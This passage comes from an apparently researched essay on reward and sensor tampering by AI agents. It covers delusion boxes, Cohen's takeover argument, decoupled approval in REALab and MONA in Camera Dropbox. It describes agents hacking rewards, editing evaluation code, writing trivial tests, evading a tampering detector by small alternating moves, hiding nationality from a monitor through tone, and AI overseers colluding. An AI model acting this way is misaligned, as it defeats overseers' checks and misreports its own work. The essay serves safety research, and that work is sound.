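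An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Programming the box is worth more than P × 1. Leaving the box alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, a figure that generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

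P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.9 from honest work must be about 91% sure before this formula guarantees that it will use the box. At an average of 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. So anything that reduces the reward for honest work, including an unreliable sensor, makes this kind of delusion attractive at a lower level of confidence.

Ring and Orseau compare a reward maximiser with a goal-seeking agent, a prediction-seeking agent and a knowledge-seeking agent. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because inputs it has written itself teach it nothing about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the world's output with their own data, so they can no longer observe it. The reward maximiser gives up less because its input includes other information besides the reward, so it can falsify the reward and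 still observe the world.

When Ring and Orseau let the environment change or delete the agent's code, the goal-seeking agent needs information about the world to survive, but using the delusion box blinds it to that information. The agent may pursue its goal without using the box, or it may first look for a state in which it can safely delude itself, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

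Everitt and colleagues argue that giving the reward function its own sensor strengthens the agent's net incentive to tamper. When the agent and the reward function share an observation, that observation affects later reward through the agent's next action, so the agent has a reason to keep it informative. The agent has no such reason to keep a separate reward sensor informative.

Sharing a sensor gives only partial protection. Everitt and colleagues also describe a small grid world in which the agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area, and can add fake diamonds to its own view. It earns the most reward by filling the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. The world is so small that the agent apparently doesn't need accurate sight. The protection is even weaker in software. A programming agent that uses a test suite to find its own mistakes would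 lose that help if it replaced the tests with ones that always pass, but it could avoid the loss by keeping a copy of the originals.

### What the agent takes its reward to be

The arguments so far assume that the agent maximises the number it receives. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that must learn from experience what its reward depends on.

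Cohen and Hutter's main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the problem that follows can't come from a badly chosen measure. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In The Decoder, they describe how a sufficiently advanced agent would interpret its past rewards, which have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The *distal* model predicts that future rewards will match the box, and the *proximal* model predicts that they will match what the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the agent's whole history fits both models equally well.

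The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model, and the agent goes on to maximise the number the camera sees. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives another example, in which an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smiling person glues a photograph of a smile to the camera's sensor.

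Moving the box farther away wouldn't prevent this. The reward still has to reach the agent, and each camera, cable or program on the way is another thing the agent could conclude its reward depends on. When the host of the podcast Hear This Idea suggested tamper-proof wiring and a Faraday cage, Cohen replied that the argument already assumes interference is very hard. He reasoned that people would switch off an agent that did anything that looked bad without first taking over the world, so tampering would be a poor way to earn reward over the long term. Even on Cohen's account, then, a barrier backed by human oversight should deter weaker agents, and the danger comes from agents strong enough to defeat both.

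In the same interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
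5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would probably let it take over the world.
6. If it is possible to win a contest against less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, the agent is likely to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 are enough to produce the test and an agent that wants to control its camera. The other two assumptions make the outcome catastrophic, because such an agent can always use more resources to make its control more secure. Cohen gives the example of an agent that is 99.9999% certain of maximal reward and still acts to raise that certainty to 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that such an agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

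An agent may test the proximal model even if it thinks that model is unlikely. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen argues that even if the intended interpretation is quite a bit more plausible, an agent with a long horizon would probably try tampering just in case, provided the test requires giving up little reward. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1 in 1,000, would gain 0.5 per step from acting on it if it is true, and plans a million steps ahead. The expected gain from testing is 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500 units of reward. If a distant sensor means the agent must give up 100 units to run the test instead of 1, it should still run it. If the agent cares only about its next five rewards, the expected gain is 0.0025 units, and almost any loss of reward would deter it. In this calculation, a short planning horizon does far more than distance to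 discourage tampering.

The assumptions can also fail when an agent's work requires it to understand cameras and computers. Cohen expects a chess program to settle on the distal model, in which reward comes from winning games. The proximal model, in which reward comes from a computer registering those wins, is much more complicated because it must include a planet and the computer, and the program could hardly test it with chess moves. An agent that already understands cameras and computers has most of the proximal model in place. Withholding read access might therefore help, if it keeps the agent's model of the reward process simple.

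Another suggestion, from the podcast's co-host, was to cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message has to reach the agent through a signal of its own, such as a button press. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless the button is pressed", which is slightly more complicated but still consistent with all the data. Enough such complications might lead the agent to ignore the proximal model altogether, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

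Designers could also have other AI systems monitor the agent and its sensor. Cohen doubts this would help if the overseers are agents of the same kind. A very advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. Reward changes the agent's network during training, and the resulting network may pursue something else. A podcast host compared this to training and breeding dogs. A dog trained with treats may end up wanting treats, but a breeder who picks the best performer from each litter can get good dogs that know nothing about the selection. If training an agent works like breeding, the agent may have no interest in the reward sensor. Turner's claim applies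 to methods that adjust a network directly from reward, such as PPO and REINFORCE, but not to agents that plan with a learned model of the world.

Cohen replies first that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal as it goes. For example, an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. Cohen calls that observation "reward", whatever the agent ultimately values, and the agent can interfere with it. Second, Cohen argues that an agent is unlikely to maximise reward far better than any person could unless it is trying to.

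Part of this disagreement is about words. Cohen accepts that a chess program might "just want to win", but describes this as an enormous bias towards the distal model. The substantive question is whether useful agents will keep learning their goals from a signal after they are deployed. An agent whose goal is fixed after training and that receives no reward once deployed has no reward sensor to tamper with. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings.

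The podcast's host raised human evolution as a further counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but few people consciously pursue that aim. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and responds only to events that have happened. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough to shape human behaviour, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate new things like these and adjust the agent in advance. This is a reason to expect training to outperform evolution at producing reward maximisers, but it doesn't establish how much better training has to be.

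Cohen treats the assumptions as uncertain. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he assigns a probability to each and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35%.

### When distance pays

An incentive to tamper does no harm if honest work is worth more, so the practical question is whether distance widens or narrows the gap. Take an agent that can earn 10 points by doing its task. A sensor near the task credits the work 90% of the time and a distant one only 60% of the time, because some readings get lost or garbled on the way. Honest work is then worth 9 points with the near sensor and 6 with the far one. Tampering costs 2 points of effort and pays 100 if it succeeds, so with a success chance of p it is worth 100p − 2. It beats honest work when

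p > (expected honest reward + cost of tampering) / payoff

The threshold is (9 + 2) / 100 = 11% for the near sensor and (6 + 2) / 100 = 8% for the far sensor. Distance has made honest work less attractive, so tampering is worthwhile at a lower chance of success.

Whether moving the sensor farther away is a good choice depends on how much it lowers p, the chance that a tampering attempt succeeds. Suppose an attempt on the near sensor succeeds half the time and is worth 48 points, against 9 for honest work. The agent then does best by tampering. If distance cuts the chance to 5%, an attempt is worth 3 points against 6 for honest work, so the agent does better by working honestly. If distance cuts the chance only to 10%, an attempt is worth 8 points, and the agent still does better by tampering. A slight gain in skill that raises the agent's chance from 5% to 10% would therefore make tampering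 the better option again, even with no change to the sensor.

A cap on the reward, the measure Holtman combines with distance, changes the picture more than distance does. If the most that tampering can pay is 10 points, the thresholds are:

| | Near sensor | Far sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for honest work | 9 | 6 |
| Tampering pays above, payoff 100 | 11% | 8% |
| Tampering pays above, payoff capped at 10 | 110% (never) | 80% |

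With the cap, tampering can't beat honest work under the near sensor, even if it is certain to succeed. Under the far sensor it can, but only for an agent that succeeds more than 80% of the time. On a hard task, the cap alone may not prevent tampering. If honest work can earn only 1 point, tampering beats it, even with the cap, when the chance of success is above 29% for the near sensor or 26% for the far one. An agent with a 50% chance against the near sensor would then tamper, while one with a 5% chance against the far sensor would not, so distance helps in this case.

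Distance may also make tampering take more effort. In the uncapped example, honest work earns 3 fewer points after the sensor is moved. If the effort of a tampering attempt also rises from 2 points to 5, the threshold returns to 11%. A designer who moves a sensor therefore has to increase the effort of tampering by at least as many points as honest work loses, or rely on a large enough fall in p.

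Sharing a sensor also changes the threshold. Suppose the near sensor is also the agent's own camera, and the agent would lose 40 points in later work by disabling it. Successful tampering is then worth 60 points instead of 100, and the near threshold rises from 11% to about 18%. Replacing that camera with a separate, distant one would lower the threshold to 8%, so the move would need to reduce p by even more.

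### Why distance weakens the honest signal

The fall from 90% to 60% is an illustration, but there is a general reason to expect some loss. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that passing a signal through further steps can't add information about its source. Let T be whether the task is done, S the sensor's reading and R the reward. If R depends on T only through S, then

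I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I(T; R) is the mutual information between T and R, the number of bits that one reveals about the other on average.

Suppose the robot completes its task half the time and a sensor reports the outcome correctly 90% of the time. The report provides about 0.53 bits of information about the outcome, out of a possible 1. If the report passes through a relay that is also 90% accurate, the final message is correct 82% of the time and provides 0.32 bits. A second such relay reduces these figures to about 76% and 0.20 bits. Each relay narrows the gap in average reward between finished and unfinished work and increases the random variation. Detecting the gap with the same confidence therefore takes roughly two and a half times as many training trials with one relay as with none, and five times as many with two.

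The inequality sets an upper limit on how much of the signal survives, and a relay that copies perfectly reaches that limit. A digital reading with good error correction can cross an ocean with almost no loss. The honest signal degrades when the distant measurement is different and cruder, such as a camera filming the shelf from across the hall, or when the extra equipment occasionally fails.

Delay weakens the reward signal even if every reading arrives intact. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 100 steps later is worth about 37% as much, so the far sensor's 6 points for honest work are worth only 2.2 to the agent when it chooses. Tampering becomes more attractive if the agent can do it close to its own computer, where the false reward arrives at once. The threshold then drops from 8% to about 4%, and a 5% chance, previously too low, is enough. Tampering becomes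 less attractive if the agent has to tamper with the distant sensor and wait just as long for the false reward. The threshold then rises to about 11%, because the loss from tampering is immediate and isn't discounted.

A delayed reward is also harder to learn from, because the agent has done many other things in the meantime. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called the *credit assignment* problem. A simple learning method raises the probability of every action that preceded a high reward, whether or not the action contributed to it. Useful actions stand out only over many trials, and more trials are needed when there are more actions between cause and reward. An item on cfoster0's page of comments and replies on the Alignment Forum describes a toy experiment that tested this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The number of samples needed for learning was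 the sum of a fixed part, which depended on the task, and a part proportional to the length of the delay. Doubling the delay therefore less than doubled the number of samples needed, though the experiment did not account for the possibility that rewards are also rare.

These losses depend mainly on the sensor's distance from the task, whereas tampering depends on its distance from the agent. A counter in a locked cage at the shelf is close to the parcels but out of the robot's reach, so it can still report quickly and accurately. However, the cage wouldn't stop an agent from staging fake scenes in front of the counter, as Holtman's agent could.

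## The case for changing what the agent optimises

A designer can leave the sensor within the agent's reach and instead change the quantity the agent maximises, so that it gains nothing by tampering. These designs don't rely on a barrier between the agent and the sensor, but each relies on an assumption about the agent's model of the world, the person who supervises it, or the way it learns.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

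Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid world called rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes stones by walking into them, and the designer wants diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area. The reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile in the grid. Stepping on the tile flips the value. At the start the values are wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. Another tile represents the user, who corrects both values when the agent visits. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. A diamond and two rocks then earn 3 points per step, while the correct function would give 1 point for the diamond alone.

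*Current-reward-function optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, changes how the agent evaluates its plans. The agent simulates the future and scores every simulated state with the reward function it has now. Let S_t be the state at step t and F_t the reward function in place at that step. An ordinary agent at step k maximises the sum of R(S_t; F_t) over future steps, and the modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; F_k). A plan to flip a value gains nothing from the flipped value. In the causal diagram, the design removes one arrow but can leave a longer route:

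- removed: ○ later reward function → ◇ reward
- remaining: □ action → ○ later reward function → □ later action → ○ later state → ◇ reward

The longer route exists because the agent's later actions will follow whichever reward function is in place at the time. An agent that plans for this has a reason to keep its current function, so in the grid world it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The designer can remove this route too, by making the agent plan as if it would always follow its current function. That agent neither avoids the user nor touches the value tiles, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

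The design needs the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other programs can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid world, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible, because it needs to know which stones to collect. Falsifying the evidence wouldn't help, since the intended reward function would stay the same. But nobody can observe that function directly, so the designer has to specify in advance how the user's behaviour reflects it. If that specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. It may also gather information by unwelcome means, such as interrogating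 the user by force.

### Seeing through a false reading

Sensor tampering is harder to remove this way. A reward function is a program, so the agent can run it on any simulated state. But the relationship between a shelf of parcels and the counter's reading is not written in any program, so the agent or its designer has to model it in order to hold it fixed.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), does this with a causal model. The designer marks some variables as delicate, meaning that the agent should not use them as a means to an end. Training then maximises only the part of the action's effect on reward that does not pass through those variables. For the parcel robot, the delicate variable would be the state of the counter. The robot would maximise O(P_a; C_d), where P_a is the number of parcels after its actual action a, and C_d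 is the state the counter would have been in under some harmless default action d. If the robot shelves 3 parcels and makes the counter register 40, it gets credit for 3. The robot can still tamper with the counter, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so. This method needs a causal model good enough to estimate what an undisturbed counter would have shown. The legitimate path to reward and the tampering path must also run through different variables. When a person has to read a post before liking it, both paths run through that person. And since the robot gets no credit for the state of the counter, it has no reason to avoid knocking it by accident.

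Everitt and colleagues discuss two other ways to reward an agent whose sensor may give false readings. They use the version of rocks and diamonds in which the agent can stick fake diamonds over its own view. The tampering path is:

□ action → ○ sensor's relationship to the world → ○ observation → ◇ reward

A *history-based* reward depends on the whole record of actions and observations instead of the latest observation alone. It adds arrows from every earlier action and observation to the reward and removes none. With this extra information, the reward function can withhold reward for tampering. In the grid world, a suitable function gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, then walks right, then stops, so an agent that detours to collect fake diamonds gets no reward.

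Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, but finding it is difficult. A designer who already knew the right sequence of moves could program them directly and wouldn't need a learning agent. A useful function has to detect success by methods the designer never thought of, which is hard if the agent can influence what the record shows. The signed command logs that Ghosh uses for software agents apply a similar idea in practice, because the verifier scores the agent's actions as well as the final files. A history-based reward also can't penalise an agent that has already replaced the reward function, so Everitt and colleagues suggest combining it with one of the protections against reward function tampering.

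A *belief-based* reward, an idea from Bill Hibbard (2012), depends on what the agent believes about the world. Many planning agents keep a summary of everything they have seen and done and use it to predict what they will see next. The reward function reads this summary, so the direct arrow from observation to reward disappears and the route becomes:

□ action → ○ sensor's relationship to the world → ○ observation → ○ belief → ◇ reward

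This path is one arrow longer, like the path through the log server in the warehouse, but a belief can correct a false observation. Suppose the parcel robot has shelved 12 parcels and then disturbs the counter until it shows 40. A log server would pass on the 40. The robot's model records the disturbance, so the most accurate belief is that the shelf holds 12 parcels and the counter is wrong. A reward function that reads this belief correctly gives a reward of 12.

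The agent might instead tamper with the model that forms its beliefs. Planning as if the current model will stay in place removes that incentive, as it did for the reward function, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model is private. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, which can be difficult when they are the internal state of a neural network. In a simple example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

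A less obvious requirement is that the true state has to help predict future observations. In the grid world, an agent that tries to add a fifth fake diamond loses all the fakes and sees clearly again. A model that predicts observations therefore has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even while fakes cover the view. If the fakes were permanent, the model could predict everything the agent would ever see without representing the real diamonds, leaving the reward function without accurate information about them.

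### Asking about one action while taking another

The designs so far rely on agents that plan with an explicit model. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes a change to the learning algorithm that works with standard deep reinforcement learning, in which feedback directly adjusts a neural network.

The feedback here is *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, including its later consequences, so the agent can maximise approval one step at a time. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken. If that action tampered with the feedback, the agent only ever receives a corrupted rating for it. In decoupled approval, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one, *a*, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, the query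 *k*. The rating then changes only the probability of *k*.

Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of *k* in state s, and let c(s′) be the amount that any tampering adds to the feedback in the next state s′. The agent receives

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

and the algorithm changes the policy π in proportion to d × ∇log π(k | s), where ∇log π(k | s) is the change in the network's parameters that makes *k* more likely. On average, the update is

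E[d ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)]

The next state depends on the action *a*, and the agent drew *k* independently of *a*. The last term is therefore a product of two averages, E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)], and the second of these is zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible queries, whose probabilities always add up to 1, so the total can't change. The offset c therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as without tampering. In ordinary approval training, *k* and *a* are the same action, so the offset is high exactly when the tampering action gets the credit, and the term doesn't split into two averages.

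A toy problem in the paper makes the difference concrete. One action deserves an approval of 1. The other deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback comes next. Call them working and tampering, and suppose the agent currently chooses each half the time:

| Feedback scheme | Average feedback for working | Average feedback for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| On the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| On an independent query | 6 | 5 |
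| On an independent query, if tampering raises only its own rating | 1 | 5 |

With an independent query, tampering raises both averages by 5, so the true difference of 1 remains. Uesato and colleagues trained agents on this problem 100 times from random starting points. The agent favoured the right action for more than 80% of training in 95 runs with decoupling and in none of the runs without it.

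In the last row of the table, the offset depends on the query, so it no longer drops out. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandising* if it raises the feedback for queries about that same action. For example, an agent might persuade a person to approve of persuasion. If the agent tampers with probability p, queries about tampering receive 10p on average and queries about working receive 1, so training reinforces tampering when p exceeds 10% and discourages it when p is below 10%. Uesato and colleagues similarly expect that the guarantee might hold if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it, and they consider their original assumption too strong for many real settings.

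A barrier and a changed objective can support each other here. If a barrier stops half of all tampering attempts, the average offset halves and the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. In ordinary approval training with the same barrier, tampering would still average 5, compared with 1 for working.

The independence has to hold throughout training, which is hard to arrange. Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for each action and usually picks the highest. When these estimates favour tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. High offsets then coincide with queries about tampering, even though the query has no causal influence on the offset. A correction that gives more weight to rare queries fixes this. On the toy problem, the agent mostly favoured the right action in 98% of runs with the correction and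 in 15% without it. An agent can therefore learn to tamper even if a causal diagram shows no path from the query to the corruption.

### What happened in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling with neural networks in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can alter the channel that delivers reward to the agent. In REALab, feedback passes through *registers*, pairs of blocks whose distance apart stores a number. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object, and doing so changes the feedback it receives.

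In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They trained each kind of agent twice and averaged over 5,000 episodes:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
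|---|---|---|
| True reward, bypassing the registers | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the top row can't gain from moving the registers, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate but lost about 7% of the return. Much of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and one-step optimisation, which reduced tampering to 18% without decoupling.

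The detector used for the penalty had caught every tampering episode in a held-out test set from a standard agent. But the agent trained with the penalty learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. The supervisor in the approval experiments did not try to recognise tampering, so the agent had no detector to evade.

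These results depend on a very good supervisor. The approval came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the true rewards, and the agents used roughly 100 million steps of experience. A person would find the ratings harder to give, because decoupling often means judging an action whose results nobody sees. In a second task, every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The supervisor there had learned to disapprove of tampering, so the task provides little evidence about the effect of decoupling.

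REALab also provides some direct evidence about distance. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust how far the registers stood from the apples, because with the registers too far away, agents didn't explore enough to learn that they could tamper. Distance prevented tampering here only by keeping the agents from discovering it. They list this as a limitation of the platform, since many real tasks bring an agent into regular contact with its source of feedback. A personal assistant, for instance, can't do its job without talking to the user who rates it.

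Even after agents had discovered the registers, distance still affected those that optimised one step at a time. The approval agents without decoupling gathered apples as intended, without detouring to the registers, until their route took them past one, which they then threw or carried around. Standard agents ignored the apples and went straight for the registers. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one-step optimisation alone may be enough to prevent tampering if every opportunity to tamper lies far from the route a good agent would take.

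Both papers warn that this kind of distance depends on how much a single action does. A register across the room is many actions away if each action moves the agent one step, but one action can set off the whole sequence of steps if it sends an instruction to a lower-level controller. An agent that issues high-level instructions may therefore be close to a sensor that would be far from an agent choosing individual movements.

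### Rewarding foresight without rewarding results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop one-step optimisation into a general training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive at later steps. In a causal diagram, those later rewards stop being utility nodes, so no path from the present action leads through a future state to anything the agent is maximising. By the graphical criterion for incentives, the agent can have an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but nothing after them.

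Their test of sensor tampering, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designer wants exactly one box in the hole, so a camera covers the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, for at most 50 steps. But it can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The step penalty doesn't deter this, because the total penalty for 50 steps is only 0.5 points and the second box adds 1.

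For the overseer, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how much future reward an agent that does the task properly would expect from each position. Blocking the camera earns nothing at once, and it doesn't help to get a single box into the hole, so a one-step agent has no reason to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for their neural-network agents:

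| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed the habit and taught the intended behaviour about as quickly as it did from scratch. It therefore changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores, whereas distance in REALab only steered the agent away from trying to tamper.

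Another experiment varied how many steps the tampering took. The grid held four semi-transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also let agents optimise over several steps instead of one. The more boxes the tampering required, the further ahead an agent could plan without learning to tamper. This is the clearest case so far of a longer tampering path helping, and it helps because the agent's planning horizon is limited. A designer would need to know how many steps the shortest form of tampering takes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate because in practice nobody will know the exact number. A limited horizon is also not an absolute guarantee. If the early steps happen to earn reward on their own, an agent with a short horizon may complete them without aiming to tamper, and the remaining steps may then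 fall within its horizon.

### What foresight costs

In Camera Dropbox, the agent trained with MONA scores with one box instead of two, which lowers its observed reward but loses nothing the designer wanted. A similar trade-off appeared when Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a sorting function, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

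MONA loses performance when the best strategy is one the overseer wouldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly, and a system trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Because of this limitation, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could still mostly detect and correct. However, they prove that if the approval comes from an expert's expected future reward, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

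Using actual outcomes to improve the forecasts can bring the problem back. In another test, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, but MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result, by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using that decision's score as approval. The summaries began to convey nationality again. The approval must therefore reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, so the measured outcome can no longer guide the earlier steps.

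Heath tested an overseer that had to be learned. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the difference between these probabilities served as approval. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, so a longer run might close much of the gap, or might produce hacking that didn't appear in the short runs.

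MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Designers can limit both problems by making each step small enough to evaluate, although a very capable agent could do a lot of damage even in a small step.

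### Cutting a path and lengthening it

The sealed room proposed by Cohen and colleagues, known as Boxed Myopic AI, applies a limited horizon to a whole episode instead of a step. By most ordinary measures, its reward is as close to the agent as it could be, because the operator who supplies it sits in the same room:

□ action → ○ operator → ◇ reward

This path is short and stays open throughout the episode. The design ends the episode when the door opens, which removes only the path through the outside world. Cohen and colleagues contrast this design with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward without such a limit and would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward.

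Lengthening the causal path would not have the same effect. Suppose rewards kept arriving for a year after the door opened. The route from the agent's words, through the people who leave the room, and back to its reward might take months and involve many steps, but an agent that planned a year ahead would still have a reason to use it. In Camera Dropbox, adding boxes to the trick prevented it only in agents whose planning horizon was too short to reach the end. Closing the episode when the door opens protects against routes of every length, as long as the agent has learned that its reward stops there.

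The proof covers that last condition only in the limit, when the agent also reaches human-level intelligence. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which presents the same design, gives only informal arguments about the earlier period.

Moving the reward farther away could even undo the design. Suppose the engineers worried about the operator's closeness to the agent and moved the operator to an office in another city, connected by a data link. The reward would now be remote, and the agent would find it harder to read the operator's face or tone of voice. But the number would have to travel through equipment outside the room while the episode was still running:

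□ action → ○ outside network → ◇ reward

The agent would have gained a reason to influence the outside world, which is exactly what the sealed room was meant to prevent.

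## Does separating the verifier reduce cheating by language-model agents?

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran experiments that varied how much access agents had to the verifier. In some, the agents were only given a task, so the results suggest how often agents cheat without being told to. In others, the instructions told the agents to cheat, so the results measure how well a verifier withstands deliberate attempts to beat it. A verifier that ordinary agents never exploit may still fail against an agent that is trying to cheat.

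### Agents that simply have a task

Atinafu and Cohen asked agents to improve a small machine-learning model, under four combinations of protection for the evaluation code and the test data. The tasks were to predict credit risk, classify images and judge the sentiment of sentences. For comparison, they ran a fixed script that tried in every episode both to alter the evaluation code and to read the test data during training:

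| Protection | Script alters the score | Script reads the test data | Ordinary agents alter the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluation code locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The script's results are largely as expected: each protection stops the attack it was designed for and has no effect on the other. Because the script does the same thing every time, 240 runs under each regime provide little more information than a few would.

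The ordinary agents were prompted to get a better score, with no mention of tampering, and they edited the evaluation code in half of all episodes. The logs showed no reads of the test data during training, though they can miss a read by a separate process. With the evaluation code locked, none of the edits changed the score, which follows almost directly from the design because the runner then computes the score from its own clean copy. Atinafu and Cohen's summary describes the attempts themselves as eliminated, but the detailed results show only that none succeeded. The lock made editing pointless, but we can't tell from the experiment whether any agent noticed and stopped trying.

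The 50% tampering rate that Atinafu and Cohen report for both models may reflect one agent type's fixed habit rather than a general tendency to tamper half the time. They used two types of ordinary agent in equal numbers, with 120 episodes each for every model and regime. If one type always edited the evaluation code and the other never did, the rate would be exactly 50% for both models. If each of the 240 episodes were a coin toss instead, the chance of tampering in exactly 120 would be only about 5%. The result is less surprising if 0.5 is a rounded figure, and there is no breakdown by agent type to settle the question.

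The models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-7B (7 billion), were also too weak to be a good guide to what current systems would do. They may have left the test data alone only because they never generated the idea of using it. The timing results are probably more informative. Locking the evaluation code lengthened the median episode by roughly 25% to 31% for the ordinary agents, which triggered many evaluations and so many extra checks. For a control agent that changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%.

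### Thirteen stronger models

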